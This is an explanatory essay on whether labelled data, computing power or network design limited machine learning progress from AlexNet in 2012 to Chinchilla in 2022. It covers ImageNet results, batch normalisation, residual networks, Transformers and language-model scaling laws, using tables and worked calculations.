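The older methods first described each photograph by features that researchers had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches. A classifier, usually a support vector machine, then learned from the labels how to weigh these features. More labels could improve the weighing but not the features, whereas AlexNet learned both. The organisers changed some categories from year to year, replacing 90 of them with dog breeds in 2012, so a difference of half a point between years means little. Still, the leading older methods had stopped improving at an error rate of about 26%, and the three best teams using them in 2012 finished within a point of each other.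 The amount of data hardly changed over the three years, so it can't explain the drop of almost ten points.

AlexNet's best-known result, 15.3%, is not in the table because it depended on additional data. The official results from ImageNet (2012) list two entries by the Toronto team, one with an error of 16.4% using only the contest images and one with 15.3% also using the wider ImageNet collection. That collection had around 15 million images, more than ten times as many as the contest set, but training on it as well lowered the error by only 1.1 points. This is a weak test of the value of data, because most of the extra images showed things outside the contest's 1,000 categories. It still suggests that by 2012 the team could not have gained much by downloading more labelled photographs.

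In *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012) studied a related task, detection, in which a program must find each object in a photograph as well as name it. The standard detectors slid a template of edge directions across the image and looked for a match. The group used Mechanical Turk to build a training set for 11 PASCAL categories that was ten times the size of PASCAL's own.

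At first, more data sometimes made the detectors worse. Most programs used a fixed setting for how closely a detector fits its training examples, regardless of how many examples there were. Once the group retuned this setting for each amount of data, accuracy rose with more data, then levelled off at about 100 examples per template and about ten templates per kind of object.

Zhu and colleagues then kept the features the same and changed the model. On a face detection test that counted both missed faces and false alarms, a set of separate templates scored 76%, while a model that assembled faces from movable parts scored 91%. Fifty training faces were enough to train a state-of-the-art version of the parts model. They concluded that "none of the models we tested will benefit greatly from more data," though they also mentioned an emerging belief that simple models with massive training sets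 might solve detection. In a later journal version, *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues expected the greatest gains to come from better representations and from algorithms that could use large datasets efficiently.

Li's sceptical colleagues were therefore largely right about the methods they knew. But Zhu and colleagues did not test deep networks, which learn their own features and so may not have the same limit as edge templates.

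### Could large networks have managed with fewer labels?

A shortage of labels had not kept large networks from leading on small tasks, and tens of thousands of labels were enough for them to do well on small images. Hinton and colleagues reduced the error on the CIFAR-10 thumbnails to 16.6% without dropout and 15.6% with it, compared with 18.5% for the best published result that didn't use altered copies of the images. Dropout also reduced the errors of a plain network on the MNIST digits from 160 in 10,000 to about 110, with no pretraining and no distorted images. On the TIMIT speech recordings, it lowered the error from 22.7% to a record 19.7%.

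Full-size photographs in a thousand categories are much harder to classify. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, trained a close copy of AlexNet many times, usually changing one thing at a time. They shrank the photographs to save computing time, which lowered all the scores. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Change | Top-1 accuracy |
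|---|---|
| None (1.2 million images) | 47.1% |
| 600,000 images | 42.5% |
| 400,000 images | 39.3% |
| 200,000 images | 30.5% |
| 32% of labels replaced by wrong ones | 40.1% |
| Layers half as wide | 41.6% |
| Layers twice as wide | 53.3% |
| Tanh units instead of rectifiers | 40.1% |

Halving the data lowered performance by 4.6 points, and halving the width of the layers lowered it by 5.5. But halving the width also cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter, because the number of connections between two layers grows with the square of their width. Narrowing the layers by a factor of 1.4, which roughly halves the arithmetic, lowered performance by 1.1 points, while widening them by the same factor raised it by 3.5. At about AlexNet's size, more data and more compute both improved performance substantially, with data perhaps slightly ahead.

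Accuracy fell quickly with less data. Cutting the training set from 400,000 images to 200,000 lowered accuracy by almost nine points, and 200,000 is still ten times the size of PASCAL VOC in 2010. A network like AlexNet would probably have failed on PASCAL if trained from random weights. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Mishkin and colleagues kept a network designed for 1.2 million images, and a smaller one might have suited the smaller sets better.

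The accuracy of the labels also mattered. Mishkin and colleagues found that training on 400,000 correctly labelled images worked about as well as training on 1.2 million of which a third had wrong labels. Tiny Images, an existing collection of 80 million thumbnails, could not easily have replaced ImageNet because its labels were the search words that had found each picture, and nobody had checked them.

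Switching to tanh units made the result seven points worse, as much as removing more than half of the data did. With sigmoid units, the type Hinton's group had used in 2006, the network did not learn at all, even with carefully chosen starting weights. Someone with the photographs and the graphics cards but only the plain training methods of 2006 would have had no working network to enter in the contest.

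### Which loss would have delayed the result longest?

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, had been one of the sceptics and was in the audience when the Toronto team presented its results. Less than five years later he wrote that, besides technical innovations such as the rectifier, "big data" and "big computation" deserved much of the credit, but he did not say which mattered most. He thought earlier collections such as Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC had too few training images.

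Malik also recalled telling Hinton that vision researchers, who regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toys, would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. ImageNet therefore served as evidence as well as training material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) argues that progress comes from a shared contest rather than from a big labelled dataset alone. The response in 2013 fits this view. Twenty-four teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. Far fewer people would have switched to these networks if a company had achieved the same accuracy on private photographs.

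One way to compare the inputs is to estimate how long the field would have needed to replace each one if it alone had been missing, though any such estimate is a rough guess.

**Methods** would probably have been the quickest input to replace. Without dropout, the July 2012 network would have lost to the older methods, and without rectifiers, AlexNet would have lost most of its lead. But more than one group had already used rectifiers by 2011, and several were looking for ways to reduce overfitting. Malik later said that dropout was "not so crucial any more" because other techniques had appeared. A delay of one or two years seems plausible.

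Labelled photographs would have taken about two years to collect once somebody decided to do it. Mechanical Turk was open to anyone, and Zhu and colleagues used it to collect their own. Half as many images might have been enough for a narrower win. It is uncertain how long someone else would have taken to decide, since Li had to persist against her colleagues' advice and nearly ran out of money. Two to five years is a reasonable range, though it would have been much longer before Mechanical Turk opened.

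The strongest advocates for **graphics cards** are Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020). *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* estimates that the cards made training 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012, and credits this speedup with AlexNet's victory. Without a 35-fold speedup, AlexNet's five to six days of training would have taken six or seven months. That might be bearable for a single run, but Hinton and colleagues had compared many designs before settling on one. At the Lugano group's estimate of how fast computing became cheaper, ordinary processors would have needed five to eight years to close that gap. A rich company could have avoided most of that wait by using many processors at once, as Google did in 2012 when it trained a network on 16,000 cores.

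For a university laboratory, losing graphics cards would probably have caused the longest delay. For the whole field, losing ImageNet might have caused just as long a delay, because companies could buy processors by the thousand but had no comparable reason to publish millions of labelled photographs. The ranges for the two delays overlap too much to rank them with confidence.

Labelled photographs were missing in 2008, and without them no group could have trained a network like AlexNet, however many graphics cards it had. They had been available for three years by 2012, when a team first combined them with a network that could learn from them and the hardware to train it. After that, more data and a larger network were both useful.

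## What limited progress from 2012 to 2017?

After AlexNet, research groups found it much easier to add computing power than labelled photographs. The ImageNet contest kept its roughly 1.2 million training images, while the largest training runs in the field grew more than 300,000-fold. The contest's best top-5 error still fell, from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.57% in 2015. More compute explains part of this fall, but the winning design of 2015 took about as much computation to train as a leading design of 2014.

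### Compute grew and the photographs did not

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used in well-known training runs. For AlexNet, they got about 5 × 10^17 FLOP by multiplying two graphics cards by 1.58 trillion operations per second per card, five and a half days of training and an assumed 33% utilisation. Counting the network's operations directly gave almost the same answer. They found that from 2012 the compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. Doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given sevenfold growth. An addendum found a two-year doubling time for 1959 to 2012.

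*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) repeated the analysis with 123 systems and found a slower growth rate for training compute.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | Ordinary | 5.7 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 months |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of systems and dates. Sevilla and colleagues find a compute doubling time of 3.7 months across all the systems they studied from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. They think this figure mixes ordinary systems with a handful of giant ones, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, on which companies spent far more than the earlier trend predicted. They first picked out the giant systems by eye and say they are not confident that the two groups are distinct. Whether or not they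 are, compute grew several times faster after 2010 than before.

OpenAI attributes this growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and less to better chips. Until 2014, most groups trained on one to eight graphics cards. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 cards, usually by giving each card different examples and pooling the resulting weight changes. Beyond some point, extra examples in each step add little, so a laboratory could buy more compute than its methods could use effectively.

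Image training sets hardly grew during this period. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) found it curious that 101-layer networks were still trained on the same million images from 2011. They attributed this mostly to the lack of a larger dataset checked by people, and partly to researchers spending a great deal of time on tuning and almost none on data.

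AlphaGo Zero, which used the most training compute in OpenAI's chart, needed no labels because it learned by playing against itself. The network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest used only about 20 times as much compute as AlexNet. A shortage of labelled photographs could explain the difference, though Go also offered a clear score and wide publicity, which may have encouraged larger training runs.

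### Keeping each layer's numbers in range

Two leading networks of 2014 were much deeper than AlexNet, which had eight layers. VGG had up to 19 and GoogLeNet had 22. Rectifiers and better starting weights had made such depths possible, but training was still slow and easily disrupted. When training changes the weights in the lower layers, the inputs to the upper layers change too. Small changes grow as they pass up through a deep network, so researchers had to adjust the weights in small steps.

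Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, dealt with this by rescaling the numbers inside the network at every training step. A program processes training images in small batches, and for each unit it does the following:

1. It collects the unit's weighted sums for all the images in the batch, and computes their mean μ and variance σ².
2. It subtracts the mean from each sum and divides by the standard deviation. Sums of 10, 12 and 14 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do sums of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400.
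3. It multiplies the result by one adjustable number, γ, and adds another, β. Training sets both, so the network can undo the rescaling where that helps.

For a weighted sum x, the result is y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The gradient calculation must account for how μ and σ² depend on the weights. When Ioffe and Szegedy left this out in early experiments, the network's parameters grew without limit. After training, the program uses fixed averages for μ and σ², so its answer for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

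With batch normalisation, a leading ImageNet network reached its old accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. If each step uses about the same compute, that is about a 14-fold gain in compute efficiency, equal to 22 months of growth in training compute at the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary systems. Combining the predictions of several such networks gave a top-5 test error of 4.8%, compared with 6.66% for GoogLeNet's entry the year before.

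Batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so the gradient is a better guide to where a large step will lead. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) gave this explanation after the method had been in use for three years. Ioffe and Szegedy had thought the method worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, but the 2018 paper showed that this stability had little to do with the benefit.

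### Why deeper networks did worse

Depth had helped AlexNet, but adding more layers could make a network less accurate. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two plain networks on the CIFAR-10 thumbnails, one with 20 layers and one with 56. The 56-layer network made more errors on both new images and the images it was trained on. A shortage of labelled data can't explain this result, because it would cause overfitting, and an overfitted network does well on its training images.

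The deeper network could have done better, but the training procedure did not find the weights that would have let it. Copying the 20 trained layers into it and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged would make it perform exactly as well as the shallow network.

Kaiming He and colleagues saw the same problem on ImageNet, where a plain 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one. Training for three times as many steps did not fix it. Vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause, because the networks used batch normalisation and the measured gradients were a healthy size. The researchers guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for later work.

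Their remedy was a small change to the wiring. In a plain network, a block of two or three layers takes in a list of numbers x and must produce the whole of its output itself. In a residual network, or ResNet, the program adds the block's input back to what the block computes:

y = F(x) + x

The block only has to learn F, the change it should make to x. If it should leave x unchanged, training can push its weights towards zero, which is much easier than getting several layers of rectifiers to reproduce their input exactly. The shortcut has no parameters and the addition takes almost no computation, so it is fair to compare plain and residual networks of the same depth.

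| Layers | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Top-1 error, plain | Top-1 error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 3.8 | not reported | 22.85% |
| 101 | 7.6 | not reported | 21.75% |
| 152 | 11.3 | not reported | 21.43% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers doubles the arithmetic. The added layers raised the plain network's error by 0.6 points but lowered the residual network's error by almost three. The 50-layer residual network lowered the error by another two points. It needed only slightly more arithmetic than the 34-layer network because its blocks do most of their calculations on a compressed version of the data.

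Better methods alone cut the top-5 error by more than a third in about a year, from 7.1% for the best single VGG network to 4.49% for the 152-layer ResNet. According to OpenAI, VGG and the ResNet each took about 10^19 FLOP to train, and they learned from the same contest images. Residual connections don't account for all of the improvement, since VGG also lacked batch normalisation, and a version of GoogLeNet that had it reached 5.81%. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 contest.

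A shortage of labeled images eventually limited the gains from adding layers. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 110 layers had a test error of 6.43%. One with 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the higher test error to overfitting, as the larger network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 images to learn from.

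Another group published a similar idea, "highway networks", in the same year. These had shortcuts that the network could open and close, though He and colleagues noted that they had not shown gains at more than 100 layers. If nobody at Microsoft had thought of the simpler version, someone else would probably have found it fairly soon.

### What 300 million photographs added

Once networks could be made deeper, Sun and colleagues at Google could test whether a lack of data was now limiting them. They used JFT-300M, an in-house collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. A program had inferred the labels from web pages, the links between them and what users clicked on. About a fifth of the labels were wrong. For example, some tortoiseshell glasses were labelled as a tortoise.

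The group trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. On COCO, a standard test of finding and naming objects, training on JFT-300M raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7. The score reached 37.4 when the network had trained on ImageNet before JFT-300M.

They also trained on samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images, and found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more images than the last. Going from 1.2 million images to 300 million takes eight doublings, so the gain on ImageNet averages about 0.2 points per doubling. Mishkin and colleagues' copy of AlexNet had gained 4.6 points from one doubling, although its training images had cleaner labels and came from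 the same categories as the test.

Network size also mattered. On COCO, the extra photographs improved a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and a 152-layer network by 3. An earlier group had trained smaller networks of the AlexNet and VGG type on 100 million pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and found that performance levelled off. Sun and colleagues suspected that those networks were too small.

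They didn't have enough compute for their own data either. They planned about ten passes through the collection but stopped after four, which took two months on 50 graphics cards. The COCO score was still climbing, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after four. They had also borrowed most of their training settings from work with a million images. For both reasons, they thought their results understated the value of data. However, the JFT network processed about seven times as many images as the ImageNet one, so some of its advantage may come from compute.

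Only a few large companies could obtain a collection like this. Even so, using 250 times as many images raised the score on the main benchmark by less than two points. More labelled photographs would have helped in 2017, but a shortage of them could hardly have been the only limit on progress.

### The same network with a later recipe

Sun and colleagues suggested that better models no longer brought large gains because ImageNet was too small to make use of all their parameters. Four years later, *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) showed that a model could still learn more from the same 1.28 million images. Wightman and colleagues retrained the 50-layer ResNet on them, using what the field had learned about training in the previous six years.

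Much of the new recipe altered the training photographs. It distorted them at random, and it blended two pictures into one, or pasted a patch of one into another, and trained the network to recognise both subjects. It also used a newer rule for updating the weights and reduced the size of the steps gradually instead of in sudden drops. The amounts of arithmetic in the table are rough estimates based on the number of passes and the size of the training images.

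| Recipe | Passes through the data | Image width (pixels) | Arithmetic relative to 2015 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 | 1 | 75.3% |
| Short, 2021 | 100 | 160 | 0.6 | 78.1% |
| Medium, 2021 | 300 | 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| Long, 2021 | 600 | 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The short recipe gained 2.8 points with less arithmetic than the original, so researchers could have used it on 2015 machines had they known it. The other 2.3 points required about twelve times as much arithmetic as the short recipe, so they are partly due to compute. These differences are much too large to be luck, since results typically varied by about 0.1 points when Wightman and colleagues repeated the medium recipe with 100 different random seeds.

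The 1.7 points that Sun and colleagues gained from JFT-300M look small beside this, although they started from a larger network and a better baseline. But the recipe's blended and pasted photographs, like Karpathy's shifted digits, worked around a shortage of images, so its success does not show that data was plentiful. Gains of this kind, together with better architectures, contributed to the 44-fold fall from 2012 to 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

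### Reading a sentence all at once

Translation programs had a different problem, which was processing all their training data. Researchers had millions of sentences that people had already translated for other purposes. The standard public sets held about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and 36 million for English–French.

Most of the best systems were recurrent, and the LSTM was the most common recurrent design. An LSTM keeps a list of numbers, its state, as a memory of the words so far. At each word, it computes a new state from the previous state and that word, so it can't process the fiftieth word until it has processed the forty-ninth, however many processors are free. A graphics card can process many sentences in parallel, but its memory limits how many, especially when they are long. Information from the first word also has to last through 49 updates to reach the fiftieth,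 and the training signal fades as it passes back through the same updates, much as it does in a deep stack of layers.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the chain. Their Transformer relates words to each other through self-attention:

1. The program multiplies the list of numbers representing each word by three sets of weights. This gives the word a query, a key and a value.
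2. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. It divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists, to stop the scores growing too large.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, using these weights.

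With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that performs step 3. Each word's update can be computed independently of the others, so a graphics card can update the entire sentence with a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of calculation it does best. Any two words are also one step apart, however far apart they are in the sentence. Because the formula doesn't account for word order, the program adds numbers that mark each word's position.

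A trained Transformer still writes its translation one word at a time. During training, though, the correct translation is already known, so the model can predict all its words at once, with later words hidden from each prediction.

For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, self-attention takes about n² × d operations and a recurrent layer about n × d². With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. This comparison overstates the Transformer's advantage because it leaves out the small fully connected network that the Transformer also applies to every word, which takes a number of operations proportional to n × d². The advantage also disappears when a text has more words than d. The Transformer more reliably reduces waiting time, because the number of sequential steps in a layer no longer grows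 with the length of the sentence.

Vaswani and colleagues compared translation models by training compute and translation quality. They measured quality with BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and show how closely a translation matches one made by a person.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google's recurrent system) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
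| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| MoE (many sub-networks, few used per word) | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On English–German, the base Transformer beat the best of these rivals with a sixth of the compute, training in 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics cards. English–French had eight times as many sentence pairs. On that task, the base Transformer came last in the table, and the big Transformer came first with about a fifth of its rivals' compute. The base model was too small to benefit fully from the larger dataset, just as the smaller ResNets gained less from JFT-300M.

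The Transformer also made it easier to split training across machines. The big Transformer took three and a half days to train in 2017. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports training one in 85 minutes on 16 machines, with a higher English–German score of 29.3. Adding many sentence pairs from the web raised this score only to 29.8 and lowered the English–French score from 43.2 to 42.1, so more data of that quality was not what translation needed most.

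### Did architecture or compute bind?

The ResNet and the Transformer both let researchers use compute that earlier designs would have wasted. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most architecture research serves this purpose by removing whatever stops a larger network from being better than a smaller one. He rejects the common view that researchers try out tweaks until the loss drops a little at a fixed budget. Residual connections let researchers add depth, and attention let them handle longer text because it avoided the LSTM's fixed-size memory and the fading of its signal over time.

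In his preceding essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge argues more broadly that performance improves smoothly with compute only after researchers have dealt with several problems together: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the rule for updating weights, and the software and machines. Any one of them can spoil the result. This would explain why the field took so long to discover the benefits of scale, even though anyone could try a bigger network. He warns that much of this is a practitioner's tacit knowledge and that some details may be wrong.

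Millidge credits residual connections with stopping gradients from vanishing or exploding, but He and colleagues found healthy gradients in the plain networks that failed. The broader argument doesn't depend on this explanation, because depth made those networks worse whatever the reason. A more serious objection is that the new methods also saved compute at modest sizes. Batch normalisation cut the training steps of an existing network, and the base Transformer performed well with little training compute. Millidge's answer is that bottlenecks usually begin as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale, so removing one often helps a small network a little and a large one a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, take the same view of later language models, and add that measurements of compute saved on small models miss the main benefit of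 architecture work.

If Millidge is right, whether architecture or compute limits progress differs before and after each invention. A design can be thought of as setting a ceiling on the compute that it can turn into accuracy. Compute may be the limit until a network reaches that ceiling, after which only a better design helps. A group with a plain 18-layer network in early 2015 was near the ceiling for depth. Doubling its arithmetic with more layers would have made the network worse, while adding shortcuts to the deeper version would have gained 3.5 points without more arithmetic. A year later, with residual connections, doubling the arithmetic by going from 50 layers to 101 gained 1.1 points.

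Despite this ceiling, a network could still improve by growing wider. When Mishkin and colleagues doubled the width of their AlexNet copy, accuracy rose by six points, for roughly four times the arithmetic. A laboratory in 2014 could therefore still have made progress without new ideas if it could afford the extra computation.

By OpenAI's estimates, the 152-layer ResNet needed about 20 times AlexNet's compute, so Krizhevsky's two graphics cards would have taken nearly four months to train it. The 50-layer version and the base Transformer would each have taken about five or six weeks, provided that they fitted in the cards' memory. Single runs of that length are bearable, but finding a good design takes many runs, most of which fail. By 2017, some researchers were using compute to search for designs directly. One project in OpenAI's list trained 12,800 networks on 50,000 small images to find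 a good architecture, using nearly 200 times as much compute as the 152-layer ResNet, which suggests that good designs were still scarce.

On this evidence, network design was the main limit on individual models until late 2015 in image recognition and until 2017 in translation. Compute was a close second, and it may have been the main limit on the pace of research, because it restricted how many designs a group could try. After 2015, image recognition had no single clear limit. Better training recipes, more labels and larger networks each added a few points of accuracy, and the largest gains came from combining them.

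## Did computing power or text limit language models from 2018 to 2022?

Unlike translation, most language tasks had no ready supply of labelled examples. To train a program to judge whether one sentence followed from another, or to answer exam questions about a passage, people had to write the examples and mark the right answers, and some collections held only a few thousand. From 2018, researchers began by training Transformers on plain text, and compute replaced labels as the main obstacle. The largest models of 2020 and 2021 were also trained on too little text, but this was a planning mistake. An influential study had led laboratories to use their compute for more parameters, and they left much of the text they had gathered unused.

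### How text became its own label

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI noted in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that labelled examples were scarce and raw text was abundant. But researchers had not agreed on what a network should learn to do with raw text, or how to transfer what it learned to other tasks. The OpenAI team chose next-token prediction, and used a Transformer where similar earlier attempts had used LSTMs.

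At each point in a passage, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 means the network typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%. A passage of 512 tokens provides about 512 right answers.

The team's model, GPT, had about 117 million parameters and went through some 7,000 unpublished books 100 times. The books held roughly a billion words, and each word served as an answer for the model to predict. By comparison, ImageNet's 49,000 workers had labelled about 14 million photographs. Training on the books is called pretraining, but unlike the layer-wise pretraining of 2006, it trains all the layers together.

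The team then added an output layer and fine-tuned the network on the labelled examples for each task, usually for only three passes. GPT set records on 9 of 12 datasets. It beat the previous best by 8.9 points on choosing the right ending for a short story and by 5.7 on school reading exams. But a shortage of labelled examples could still limit results. On a dataset with only 2,490 of them, GPT scored 56.0%, below the 61.7% of an earlier LSTM trained on several tasks at once.

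Later models needed fewer labels. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to use the words on both sides of a gap, and raised the record on a standard set of language tests by 7.7 points, again with light fine-tuning. Radford, Wu and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Their model, GPT-2, trained on millions of web pages and matched or beat three of four older systems at answering questions about a document, without using the dataset's 127,000 or more labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the text GPT-3 was to continue, and did not change its parameters.

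### Parameters, tokens and compute

For each token, a Transformer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing the gradients then takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, a rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The table applies this rule to the main models of the period, counting a token each time the model trains on it.

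| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 117 million | over 100 billion | about 10^20 | about 1,000 |
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | 355 million | about 2 trillion | 4 × 10^21 | about 5,700 |
| A model of GPT-2's size | 1.5 billion | about 130 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | about 90 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 |

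The table uses RoBERTa-Large in place of BERT, which had a similar design and 345 million parameters but a shorter training run. The third row uses the standard length of Kaplan and colleagues' training runs. From GPT to GPT-3, compute grew about 3,000-fold and parameters 1,500-fold, while the number of tokens processed at most tripled. Until 2019, teams spent much of their compute on repeated passes through modest amounts of text. Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than usual, citing Kaplan and colleagues' analysis as the reason.

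Text did not run out. Brown and colleagues had about 499 billion tokens after filtering, and GPT-3 trained on about 240 billion different tokens, slightly less than half. They sampled more often from the sources they thought best, so GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 44% of the filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gathered 2.35 trillion tokens and trained its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on 300 billion of them, or 12.8% (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Scaling Language Models*, 2021).

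The repeated passes through Wikipedia suggest that the text researchers valued most was already a little scarce. Ordinary web text was not.

### Advice to build bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as they increased any one input, provided the others were plentiful. It was proportional to N^−0.076 for parameters, D^−0.095 for tokens and, when they divided the compute optimally, C^−0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the tokens lowers it by about 6%.

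The case for bigger models rested on how fast they learned, since these figures alone would not favour parameters over text. A large model reached a given loss after fewer tokens than a small one. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training should stop when the loss was still about 10% above its eventual level. This took 2.7 times as many parameters as training a smaller model to within 2% of its eventual level, but 65% less compute.

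"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the compute used for training. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens.

Other laboratories built similar models. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, so it was three times the size of GPT-3 but trained on slightly less text.

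Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas could not hold indefinitely, because with the number of training tokens growing so slowly, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps ten times more or less, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Training GPT-3 four months later took more than a third of that compute, and training Gopher took more than half. Given the tenfold uncertainty, the largest models were already in the range where the advice might fail.

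### Three estimates and one large test

In March 2022, a DeepMind team revised the advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
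2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. The smallest models had too few parameters, and the largest used up the budget after too few tokens. The best size lay in between.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs.

The estimated exponents for parameters were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below Kaplan's 0.73. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. In practice, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two.

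Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same text collection. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Chinchilla also needed much less computing power to run because it was smaller.

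Only part of this improvement came from the new division of compute. Chinchilla also used a better rule for updating its weights and kept a more precise copy of them during training. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, these two changes clearly improved performance on their own. The comparison at Chinchilla's scale also relies on only two runs.

### Gopher and Chinchilla in one formula

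The third method produced a formula that separates a shortage of parameters from a shortage of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters (N), and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens (D). The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

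For Gopher, N is 280 billion and N^0.34 is about 7,800, so the parameter term is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052. D is 300 billion and D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the data term is 410.7/1,635, or 0.251. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data term. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the parameter term to 0.083, but its additional training text lowers the data term to 0.163. The total predicted loss falls from 1.993 to 1.937.

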